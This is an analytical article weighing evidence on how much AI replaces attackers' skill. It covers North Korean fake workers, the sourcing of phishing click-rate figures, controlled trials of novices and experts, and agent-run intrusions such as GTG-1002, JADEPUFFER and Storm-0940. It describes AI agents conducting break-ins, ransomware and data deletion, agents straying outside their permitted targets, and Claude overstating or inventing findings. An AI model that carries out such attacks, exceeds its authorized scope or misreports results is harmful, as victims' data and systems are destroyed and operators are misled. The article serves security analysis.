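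If Anthropic is right, AI has replaced both language and technical skill for these workers and changed whom North Korea can send. Workers used to train for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University, which limited their number. Anthropic (2025) wrote that AI had "eliminated this constraint".

Two months earlier, however, Microsoft had called the workers "highly skilled" and said that some victims had described them as among their most talented employees. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The scheme involves thousands of people, and the weakest programmers probably ask a model the most questions, so they would account for most of Anthropic's records, while a very good programmer might hardly appear in them. The employers' praise is also weak evidence of unaided skill, because an employer sees only the finished code.

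Anthropic has good but indirect evidence that the workers depended on AI. It knows what they asked for, but not what they could have done without help. It also says in one place that they "appear unable" to do basic tasks and in another that they "cannot" do them. The claim about training goes further, and Anthropic published no evidence that North Korea had started sending out people with less training, which it would need to support that claim. It also didn't report whether the workers missed deadlines or lost their jobs after it banned their accounts.

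The case that AI replaces skill is stronger for language than for code. A remote job requires written English all day, and a worker who has to ask what an emoticon means would struggle to keep up with colleagues' chat unaided. Before AI, such a worker could have kept quiet, used a translation program or asked a teammate. All of these are slower, and someone who takes 20 minutes to answer a casual message will soon seem odd. AI replaces enough language skill to let people maintain a false identity that they otherwise could not.

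AI does little of the accomplices' work, so it does not replace them. Once a worker is hired, somebody in the right country has to receive the company laptop, connect it to the internet and install software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Accomplices also open bank accounts, buy SIM cards and turn up when the employer wants to meet in person. Three of the five people in the January 2025 indictment were accomplices of this kind.

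Working from a distance also leaves traces that better English cannot hide. Microsoft looks for accounts that sign in from two places in less time than a person could travel between them, typically a Western country and China or Russia.

### Where does the 54% click rate come from?

The success of a phishing email is easier to measure than that of a fake worker. In its April 2026 post on the abuse of AI, Microsoft said it was seeing click-through rates "reach 54%" when attackers use AI, compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. It called this a 450% increase in effectiveness.

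The 450% figure is wrong. A rise in the click rate from 12% to 54% is an increase of 42 percentage points, or 350%. The higher rate is 4.5 times the lower one, but a 450% increase would have taken it to 66%.

Where the click rates came from matters more than the slip. "We are seeing" suggests that Microsoft measured them in real attacks, but the post gives no source. Its only footnote cites the company's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* and is attached to a passage about where attacks happen. The footnote fits that passage, since Microsoft (2025) put the US share of affected customers at 24.8% and the post says "nearly 25%".

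Both rates match an experiment from late 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported click rates of 54% for emails that AI had researched and written, and 12% for a control group. It correctly described the AI emails as performing 350% better. Microsoft's post does not name the study, but the experiment is probably the source, because both rates are unlikely to match by coincidence.

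If so, the 54% comes from a few dozen volunteers at universities. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation, and divided them at random into four groups of about 25. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, since a warning about phishing would have spoiled the test, and explained the deception afterwards.

- **Control group.** The researchers took the text of real spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. The final version mentioned a research seminar. 12% clicked.
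- **Human experts.** All the members of this group got the same email, in which a researcher at a well-known university offered places on research projects. 54% clicked.
- **AI alone.** An AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, and used it to compose an individual email about the person's own work. 54% clicked.
- **AI with human checks.** The tool did the same work, but the researchers could correct the profile or the text before the email went out. 56% clicked.

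Each group had only about 25 people, so 12% is about three people, 54% is 13 or 14, and the two-point advantage of adding human checks is less than one person. With groups that small, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 35% to 72%. The experiment is good evidence that the AI emails did better than the spam, but it could easily have missed a substantial difference between AI and the experts.

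Microsoft left out the experts, whose emails, written without AI, were clicked just as often as the AI's. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that AI by itself raises the click rate. The AI's and the experts' emails were both relevant to the reader and carefully written, and the spam was neither, so the increase from 12% to 54% mostly reflects the difference between good and bad phishing.

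### What would a tie with human experts mean?

AI would still matter if it only matched human experts, because experts are scarce and slow. The researchers timed themselves doing the AI tool's work by hand for four targets, and needed about 34 minutes for each. The tool did it for around four cents per target. At those rates, writing to 1,000 targets would take an attacker about 570 hours by hand or cost $40 with AI, so even an expert could work far faster with it.

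AI could replace skill for a beginner by giving them an expert's results without an expert's knowledge. But the experiment included no beginners. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) explain that they did the manual work themselves so that the timings would reflect experienced professionals. To measure skill replacement, they would have needed to compare novices writing alone with novices writing with AI.

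The AI emails also drew on a good deal of expert skill. The researchers tested and revised their instructions for the model until these ran to more than 2,000 characters, and included the same established persuasion techniques that the human experts used. A beginner who simply asked for an email might have got a worse one. But an expert has to write such instructions only once, and can then sell them to any number of beginners.

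The comparison with the experts was also uneven, because they wrote a single email for 25 people while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. Among those who explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups said the personal details had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group. An expert who had researched each person might have done better than the AI.

A much larger experiment suggests exactly that. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to more than 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They ran openly available models on local computers, as an attacker might to avoid notice. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote emails by hand to 100 randomly chosen employees, using the same kind of information and spending at most seven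 minutes on each.

| Experiment | Email | People reached | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Altered spam | About 25 | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | One email by experts | About 25 | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Individual emails by AI | About 25 | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Individual emails by AI, checked by people | About 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | One email written by a person | About 1,900 | 4.1% |
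| Czybik and colleagues | One email written by AI | About 1,700 | 3.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Individual emails by AI | About 3,200 | 10.0% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Individual emails by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |

AI and people did about equally well when each wrote a single email for everybody. When they wrote to each person separately, the emails from the human researcher, an expert who spent seven minutes on each, worked 2.4 times as often as the AI models' emails.

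Czybik and colleagues did not use the strongest models available, and they regard their results as a lower limit on what attackers could achieve. Models have improved a great deal since, so the human advantage, which was already shrinking, may have disappeared. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's team, as Czybik and colleagues summarize it, emails written by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, and emails written by skilled people reached up to 79%.

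The benefit of personalizing with AI was probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers could personalize emails only for employees they found information about online. Most of those who got a general email had no such information online, and the two groups behaved differently. Among employees with information online, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked on the general AI email, depending on how much there was to find. Compared with that rate, personalizing raised clicks by perhaps half, whereas the headline comparison suggests it nearly tripled them.

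More information did not make the AI emails more effective, either. People with the most material online clicked about half as often as the others. They may have been more careful, or the models may have made poor use of long profiles. The researchers found that the profiles followed the material's wording less closely as the material grew, which risked losing useful details.

The overall click rates were far below 54%, partly because the university had warned its staff that phishing tests were coming and told them to delete anything suspicious. Heiding's volunteers, by contrast, had signed up to receive emails. Neither group is typical, but the gap is a good reason not to expect attackers using AI to achieve a 54% click rate.

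The value of the human advantage depends on the attack. The AI emails cost about three cents each and produced 330 clicks. At the researcher's success rate, getting that many clicks by hand would take around 1,360 emails and 160 hours, or four working weeks. The model is the better choice for a criminal who wants as many passwords as possible, but a spy who needs one particular official to click would do better to spend seven minutes writing the email by hand, perhaps using a model to check it.

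Neither experiment tested writing in a language the attacker doesn't know, which the criminals targeting the pump maker have to do. AI's tie with experts might therefore understate how much it helps attackers who are skilled at deception but can't write in their victims' language. The fake IT workers who needed help with ordinary messages are better evidence on this point than any of the click rates.

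### Has AI made phishing more common?

Better phishing emails should lead to more break-ins, and Microsoft's latest incident figures seem to fit. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's October 2026 *Digital Defense Report* found that attackers got in through phishing in 23% of incidents in 2026, up from 7% in 2025. The magazine attributes the rise "likely partly" to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce convincing personal messages in bulk.

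But other social engineering (deception that Microsoft did not count as phishing) fell from 15% to 7% over the same period. Attackers can use AI for that too, for example by cloning a voice for a phone call. If AI were making deception more effective in general, this share should probably have risen as well.

The two categories of deception together grew from 22% of incidents to 30%, an increase of about a third, while phishing alone more than tripled. Some attackers may have switched from one method to the other. Analysts may also have changed how they sort attacks that combine several tricks. In its 2025 report, Microsoft described attackers who flood a victim with email, then telephone and pose as the IT department on Teams, Microsoft's chat service. An analyst could reasonably put that attack in either category.

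Even the 2025 baseline is uncertain. A chart in the 2025 report shows phishing at 6% and social engineering at 10% for the year to June 2025, or 16% together, but elsewhere the report attributes 28% of breaches to the two combined. The chart also includes the 20% of cases in which investigators did not find how the attackers got in, and leaving those out would explain part of the difference. Deception's share either nearly doubled or hardly changed by 2026, depending on which figure is the right comparison.

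These figures are also shares of incidents, so they can rise without any increase in phishing. If attackers had used stolen passwords less often, for example, every other method would have made up a larger share. The share for exploitation of public-facing applications, such as websites, also rose, from 15% to 24%, so the combined share of the remaining methods must have fallen. The published shares don't show whether Microsoft's customers suffered more phishing break-ins or fewer of the other kinds.

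Attackers' success also depends on their tools. Microsoft reported that Tycoon2FA, a subscription phishing service, accounted at its peak for about 62% of the phishing attempts the company blocked each month. Its main attraction was that it captured a victim's login session as well as the password, which defeated many two-step login checks. Subscribers could therefore break into more accounts from the same number of clicks, however the email was written. After Microsoft and its partners seized 330 of the service's web addresses in March 2026, several major phishing techniques declined, which Microsoft attributed partly to the seizure.

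AI alone doesn't easily explain the timing of the rise. Microsoft reported an influx of perfectly written emails in February 2024. Yet in the 2025 report's chart, phishing fell from 8% of incidents in the year to June 2024 to 6% in the following year, when attackers already had models that wrote fluently. AI may have contributed to the later rise, particularly if attackers had by then automated the research as well as the writing. To find out, Microsoft would have to report how many of the successful emails show signs of AI and whether people clicked on those more often than on the rest.

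## How far does AI replace technical skill?

Within four weeks in 2026, Microsoft gave two very different accounts of how much technical skill attackers still need. In its March report, it wrote that AI lets attackers update their malware more often without needing deep expertise at every stage of development, though people still direct the work. On 2 April, it wrote that the barrier to launching sophisticated attacks "has collapsed", and that a motivated individual with the right tools and some patience could now do what once took the resources of a nation-state or a well-organized criminal enterprise.

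The March statement is modest. A malware developer might be good at stealing data but poor at hiding from antivirus software, and could use a model to make up for that weakness. To support the statement, Microsoft would need to identify a group that used AI to produce a kind of working code that none of its members could write before, even if they were highly skilled in every other way.

The April statement would need much more evidence. Microsoft would need cases in which people with little training attacked reasonably well-defended targets in ways that only a state or a large gang could manage before. It would also have to show that AI made those attacks possible, since a beginner with money could buy malware or rent a phishing service before ChatGPT existed.

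The April post contains no case like that. Its one detailed example is the phishing service Tycoon2FA, which Microsoft linked to nearly 100,000 compromised organizations since 2023. Tycoon2FA lowered the skill barrier for attackers by renting them skilled people's work. Microsoft asserted that AI was lowering that barrier for attackers in general, but added that their techniques had not fundamentally changed.

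Microsoft was more careful in its October *Digital Defense Report*, where it credited criminal markets with lowering the barriers to entry and wrote that AI was "likely to compound this trend".

### Coral Sleet's malware

Microsoft's main evidence on malware in March was OtterCookie, which it attributes to Coral Sleet. Anthropic links the same malware to a North Korean campaign called Contagious Interview, in which hackers offer software developers fake jobs and give them coding tests that hide malware.

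According to one of the chatty comments in OtterCookie, the program will for now only report that somebody has to start something by hand. A programmer working alone has little reason to write such a comment, and in malware it also helps whoever captures the code. An AI model tends to write comments like this to explain unfinished work to the person who asked for it. Models also often put emojis in status messages, and few people would bother to add green check marks and red crosses to malware.

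Still, these signs are weak evidence. Microsoft called them only "consistent with" AI-assisted creation. Many programmers put emojis in status messages, and an attacker could have copied code from one of them. To show how much weight each sign deserves, Microsoft would have to measure how often it appears in code that people wrote without AI.

Microsoft and Amazon disagree about some of the signs that AI wrote a piece of code. Microsoft tells defenders to look for needlessly elaborate structure, while Amazon's analysts, in a case from February 2026, treated simplistic structure as a sign, along with more effort spent on formatting than on function. Both companies list wording that restates the obvious, so that sign may be fairly dependable. But structure is poor evidence if code can look AI-written by being either too complex or too simple.

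Even proof that a model wrote OtterCookie wouldn't show that Coral Sleet needed a model to write it. An expert who uses a model to save time ends up with the same check marks in the code as a beginner. Coral Sleet was evidently a working hacking group before its output rose sharply.

Anthropic's experience with the campaign also suggests the hackers didn't depend on any particular model. They opened four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's automated checks banned two immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending a request. According to Anthropic, the hackers have since developed new malware, including OtterCookie. They may have used another company's model or written the first version themselves.

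Coral Sleet's use of AI went well beyond the simple scripting help that groups wanted in 2024. Its use of AI to rewrite malware is the likeliest case of AI replacing technical skill. A group used to need someone who knew a programming language to rewrite a program in it. Microsoft didn't say whether Coral Sleet already had such a person.

### Attackers who seemed to lack the skill

Better evidence comes from attackers who showed their limits in other ways. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that probably wanted money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices guard the edge of an organization's network.

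AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but struggled with anything that needed custom work. AWS could judge this unusually well because the attacker had left plans, notes, tools and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

AI made up for much of this. The attacker used models from at least two companies. One was used to write tools and draw up attack plans with time estimates and expected chances of success. The attacker used a second for help inside particular networks. In one case, the attacker gave it a full map of a victim's systems, including working passwords, and asked how to get further. AWS thought the number and variety of tools would normally point to a well-resourced development team.

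The attacker did not have to exploit a flaw in the firewalls, though, because their management pages were open to the internet and had weak passwords with no second login check. The attacker then took complete password databases from several organizations and targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware. AWS did not report any ransom demands.

In notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures against better-defended targets, because the victim had patched the flaw, had closed the necessary connection, or was running a version of the software that the attack didn't fit. The attacker described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". The models supplied technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attempt had failed. After such failures, the attacker usually moved on to an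 easier target.

AI therefore replaced several programmers in this campaign, but it did not supply the judgement of an experienced intruder. At the pump maker, this attacker would have got in if the firewall had an obvious password, and might have left with every employee's login. A second login check would probably have sent the attacker elsewhere. Breaking into hundreds of firewalls in under six weeks is a lot for someone of modest ability, but it falls well short of what Microsoft meant by the resources of a nation-state. There were also fewer than 600 victims, because some organizations owned several of the firewalls.

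Anthropic's August 2025 report describes two earlier cases that sound more dramatic. In one, a single criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data and demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more. Claude looked for weak points, helped with the break-ins, disguised malware, sorted the stolen files and worked out what to demand from each victim.

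This criminal was probably not a beginner. Anthropic found a file of standing instructions for Claude that set out the criminal's preferred methods in some detail, which suggests familiarity with the work. Anthropic also described AI as speeding up the work, writing that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand. The criminal seems mostly to have used AI in place of colleagues.

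The ransomware seller in the same report is a clearer case of AI replacing skill. The seller, who was based in the UK and had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, used Claude to develop ransomware and offered packages for $400 to $1,200. The software could encrypt a victim's files, delete the copies needed for recovery and hide from security programs. Anthropic thought the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), refers to a criminal "with only basic coding skills".

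As with the fake IT workers, Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from the requests it saw. It also described the ransomware's capabilities but no attack in which a buyer used it. Malware that looks capable to an analyst can still fail on a real network, and a seller who cannot fix faults alone will struggle to deal with customers' complaints, especially after Anthropic has closed the account. The change was small for buyers, because they could already get ransomware from more competent sellers.

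The report also describes skilled attackers, at least one of whom had much more ambitious aims. An attacker whom Anthropic considered Chinese used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam, across 12 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. Anthropic credited this person or group with expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. The apparent victims included major telecommunications companies and government databases. A Russian-speaking malware developer already knew the inner workings of Windows well but left much of the coding to Claude. Samples of the malware reached a public malware-scanning site within two hours of Claude writing the code.

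An expert carried out the most serious espionage in the report, which suggests that skill still gives attackers an advantage even when they use AI. But Anthropic selected these few cases, so they can't establish a pattern.

### What happens when researchers test people with and without AI?

Anthropic and AWS had to guess what their attackers could have done without AI, but researchers can measure the difference AI makes by giving it to some people and withholding it from others.

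*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research organization RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half of them could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

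The models helped surprisingly little. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Most of the differences in completion could have been due to chance. Novices gained most on the first questions, and the researchers thought AI had given them some basic knowledge or the motivation to keep going. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes something similar in an IT professional who was new to hacking contests, though one person's experience is weak evidence.

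Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups.

Novices did much better in a narrower test. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original code. Attackers use it to find flaws, and defenders use it to study malware. The researchers gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each and let them use AI on one, chosen at random. With AI, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts. The experts hardly improved, and false answers from the model sometimes misled them, especially about where the flaws were.

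The "novices" in this study had already used language models for reverse engineering, and they included students who had taken courses in malware analysis. Someone without that background might have gained much less. But *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) also found that non-experts became significantly better at a defensive task, detecting intrusions in network data, when they worked with a model.

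A hacking contest produced the opposite pattern. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports results from 1,078 teams that had three days to solve 36 challenges. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contest, found that the 120 teams with AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the rest. Among elite teams the figure was as high as 4.1, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The contest did not assign agents at random, so the elite teams that used them may have been stronger to begin with.

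The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. A novice can understand a piece of code after a model explains it in a few sentences. A long attack involves many decisions, and an expert is more likely to notice when an agent has spent an hour on something hopeless. AWS saw this weakness in the FortiGate attacker, who had good instructions but didn't know what to do when they stopped working.

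Better agents need less human help, however. In the spring of 2026, RAND's researchers repeated their simulated attacks using Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had mostly failed the harder challenges after up to eight hours with a chatbot. The researchers gave the agent simple requests that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

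This is the strongest support for Microsoft's April claim, and it came out almost three months later. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, and that it was reasonable to assume novices would be able to break into many unpatched systems very soon, if they couldn't already. The test has some limits as evidence for that conclusion. The researchers operated the agent themselves instead of recruiting new novices. One model saved time by building on progress another had left on the target. Most importantly, as the researchers pointed out, nobody was defending the simulated systems.

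*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a less predictable task. The researchers asked 40 people with experience of penetration testing, or authorized break-ins, to find as many security problems as they could in a simulated company network in eight hours. More serious problems earned more points. The researchers paired people with similar experience and gave one person in each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. They also had the same agent try the task once by itself.

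| | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Average number of problems found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Strayed outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

AI clearly helped, since the person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The agent on its own scored above the average of either group. A beginner who only started the agent could apparently have outscored most of the unaided testers.

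But in its single run alone, the agent didn't get past the outer part of the network, whereas most people who worked with it did. Human direction may well explain the difference, since Yu and colleagues found that participants often chose the next target or method when the agent reported an obstacle. However, one failed run is weak evidence that the agent couldn't have succeeded alone, because seven of the 20 people with AI failed too.

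The best result came from someone working without AI, and the unaided group found 16 problems that nobody with AI did, 11 of them serious. The people with AI also strayed outside the permitted targets far more often, 505 times in total compared with 8. Those limits wouldn't apply to a criminal, but stray activity of this kind could set off alarms.

The agent's failure doesn't necessarily contradict RAND's second test. The researchers used different models, and a large network with no set route through it is harder than a prepared challenge with a known solution. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model partly because it rarely refused requests on safety grounds. Attackers may choose models for the same reason, and some will end up with a weaker one.

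These tests and the FortiGate case support a narrower version of Microsoft's April claim. By mid-2026, an untrained person with a good agent could probably break into an unmonitored system with known flaws. The published tests don't show that the same person could get through a well-defended network, where attackers have most needed a state's resources.

### From flaw to attack in a day

Weaponising a known flaw, or turning it into a working attack, used to be specialist work. In a November summary of its latest *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) put the median time from a flaw's "discovery in the wild" to its weaponisation at less than 24 hours. It also said that finding and weaponising flaws now often takes no more than a well-written prompt.

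The median measures how fast attackers work, not who they are. It could fall because beginners used AI, because experts used AI, or because experts worked faster without it. To show AI's effect, Microsoft would need to separate the attacks that involved AI from the rest. The starting point of the measurement is also unclear, because security companies often use "in the wild" for attacks on real victims, and if a flaw was first discovered in such an attack, somebody had already weaponised it.

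The figure can cover only flaws that attackers weaponised, which are probably a small minority of those published. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) counts nearly 40,000 newly published flaws in the first half of 2026. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added just over 110 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The catalogue is incomplete, but it probably isn't missing tens of thousands. CISA added most of the 110 or so within a week of their disclosure, so a company that takes a month to install patches is too slow to protect itself against the flaws that matter most.

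Microsoft's red team, which tests systems by attacking them with permission, has a plausible explanation of how AI contributes. Every patch points attackers to the flaw it fixes, as the exploit_agent operation showed. Finding that flaw often takes reverse engineering, the skill in which the novices in Basque and colleagues' study caught up with experts. If AI makes reverse engineering faster and more reliable, more attackers can use each patch, and sooner.

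The red team thinks AI "collapses the effort" of finding and using existing ways in but creates no new class of attack. The FortiGate campaign fits this view because it exploited weak passwords, a long-standing problem. The intrusions Microsoft had seen that were run largely by AI agents also fit, since they consistently began at internet-facing services with known flaws.

AI might save an expert only an afternoon, but a novice used to need years of training, and if AI removes most of that, many more people can attempt the same attack. The pump maker might have run an unpatched server for years without trouble because the few people who could break into it had more profitable things to do. The firm can no longer rely on being too small to bother with once anyone with $20 and a free hour can try.

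## How much of an attack do people still run?

The agent in RAND's second test needed almost no human help. At least one group of attackers was already working in a somewhat similar way when Microsoft wrote in March 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale. The public account of that group had appeared almost four months earlier.

### The campaign Anthropic stopped in 2025

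In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into organizations. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

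GTG-1002 built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude, which mostly ran freely available hacking tools. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from research to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to take.

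In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while a person worked for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a database, copying it and sorting the contents, while a person worked for 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did roughly 3 to 5% of the work in these examples. That is less than the 10 to 20% Anthropic estimated for the whole campaign, perhaps because choosing targets and setting up the framework took people longer.

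Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Microsoft gave much the same reason in March for attackers' limited use of agents.

Some security researchers doubted the 80 to 90% figure. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* covers the criticism, including from Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security firm Phobos Group. He didn't believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic does not seem to have published a reply. Tentler's objection looks weaker now that other companies have described attacks run by agents.

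A more lasting problem is that Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated the percentage, beyond saying that it was based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. If the figure counts actions, it would be high for almost any automated attack, since an ordinary scanning program checks thousands of addresses after one person starts it. The list of decisions people still made themselves is more informative. Anthropic also published no server addresses or code from the campaign, so outsiders had little to check.

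A campaign against 30 organizations is hardly large-scale use, so this case doesn't contradict Microsoft's March statement. But Microsoft's clearest example of attackers using agents was Coral Sleet building websites and testing malware, whereas GTG-1002 had used agents inside victims' networks six months earlier.

### From laboratory tests to real attacks

Microsoft updated its account in the *Digital Defense Report* of 1 October 2026. Microsoft's November summary of the report gives this sequence:

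1. From September to November 2025, AI helped to run a campaign, as in Anthropic's case.
2. From April to June 2026, models carried out complete attacks in laboratories.
3. In July 2026, autonomous attacks on real victims began to appear.

In lab tests, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. Long attacks are difficult because one error can ruin the later steps that depend on it. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and couldn't retry would finish all 32 steps about 19% of the time.

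Agents can try again after a mistake, though. As in RAND's tests, nobody was defending the network, so a wrong guess only slowed the model down.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar result. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Microsoft's summary treats this as an independent finding, but the two descriptions are so alike that they may refer to the same simulation, so it is safer not to count them as two confirmations.

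Microsoft's summary also puts open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones at running attacks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could first complete such a test between about November 2026 and January 2027. Attackers could then run it on their own computers, where account bans would not stop them.

Real attacks began a little before July. The security firm Sysdig published the first account of one on 1 July, after seeing related sessions weeks apart, and Microsoft investigated a related case from early June. Attackers were therefore trying this on real victims during the laboratory tests.

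Microsoft reported that the volume of AI-run activity remained low and that most complex intrusions still had meaningful human direction. Yet according to Infosecurity Magazine, the report also said that sophisticated groups' customized campaigns need only limited intervention from their operators. GTG-1002 would fit both descriptions of human involvement, since its operators spent only minutes on some break-ins but used that time to decide whether to proceed.

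The finding about volume may have been out of date when Microsoft (2026) published it. The report was based mainly on the year to June 2026, and within three weeks of its publication Microsoft described a much larger campaign.

### JADEPUFFER and Storm-3168

The attack that Sysdig described on 1 July was smaller, but an AI agent seems to have done more of it alone. Clark (2026) called it the first documented case of ransomware in which a language model ran the whole operation. The paper's title, *JADEPUFFER*, is Sysdig's name for the attacker.

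The agent got into an internet-facing server through a known flaw and collected passwords and access keys. It then attacked the real target, a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. After that, it deleted whole databases.

Sysdig could see the commands but not the instructions behind them, so Clark had to infer that an agent was directing the attack. The code was full of comments explaining why each target was worth attacking, which few people would write in a command they meant to use once. The agent's error handling is stronger evidence. After one failed login, it took 31 seconds to work out the likely cause and send a working 15-line fix. A person could hardly have read the error and written the correction in that time. A prepared script could have reacted as quickly, but only if its author had foreseen that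 fault, and the agent also recovered from several unrelated ones.

This is good evidence that no person was typing the commands, but weaker evidence about who planned the attack. The agent signed in to the database server with an administrator's password, and Sysdig did not see where that password came from. A person may have supplied it, and may have picked the victim too.

If anyone was supervising the agent, they did it badly. The agent displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so according to Clark the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The agent's code also included a claim that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

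The payment address is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, which models have probably seen many times in training, but it also belongs to a working wallet. Clark couldn't tell whether the operator controlled that wallet or the model had copied the example. If the model had copied it, the victim's money would have gone to a stranger.

Clark concluded that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. The case supports that conclusion for breaking into neglected servers and destroying data, but it is much weaker evidence about extortion, because a criminal who cannot return the data will find it harder to persuade the next victim to pay.

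Microsoft tracks the same attacker as Storm-3168. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, September 2026) describes an attack on a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The attackers had taken over two service principals, which are accounts that programs use to sign in. The attack lasted about 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026).

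For nearly 16 of those hours, the attackers used one account to look around the customer's systems, making a little over 300 requests. That is about one every three minutes, a pace a person could easily match. They worked much faster with the other account, trying to delete more than 100 storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of the deletions worked.

They also tried to delete several databases, but every attempt failed because the requests used a version of Azure's interface that did not support the operation. The agent in Sysdig's case had repaired its errors within seconds, but the one here apparently never found the fix. The rapid deletions alone do not prove that the attackers used AI, since a simple script could have made them. A defender who had noticed the first account would have had most of a day to prevent the deletions.

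### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

On 21 October 2026, Microsoft published the case that does the most to make its March statement outdated. *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes attacks by Storm-0940, a group the company considers aligned with the Chinese state. By September the group was using AI agents against hundreds of organizations worldwide, in sectors such as defence, energy, government and semiconductors.

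The agents ran on ARTEX, the openly available framework that several other groups later used. It is meant for penetration testing, coordinates a team of agents and works with any AI model. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that it can take a test from initial research to removing data with little human involvement.

The best-known victim was ConnectWise, which sells software for managing companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service protects customers' data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so they had already given it extensive access. Storm-0940 gained control of several identities that ConnectWise's applications used to sign in, so it could present itself to customers' systems as software they trusted.

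Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's figures of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute and over 2,250 tenants (individual organizations' areas of Microsoft's cloud) that the group managed to "reach" with ARTEX. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes the 2,250 as attempted sign-ins, so "reach" may not mean that the group broke in.

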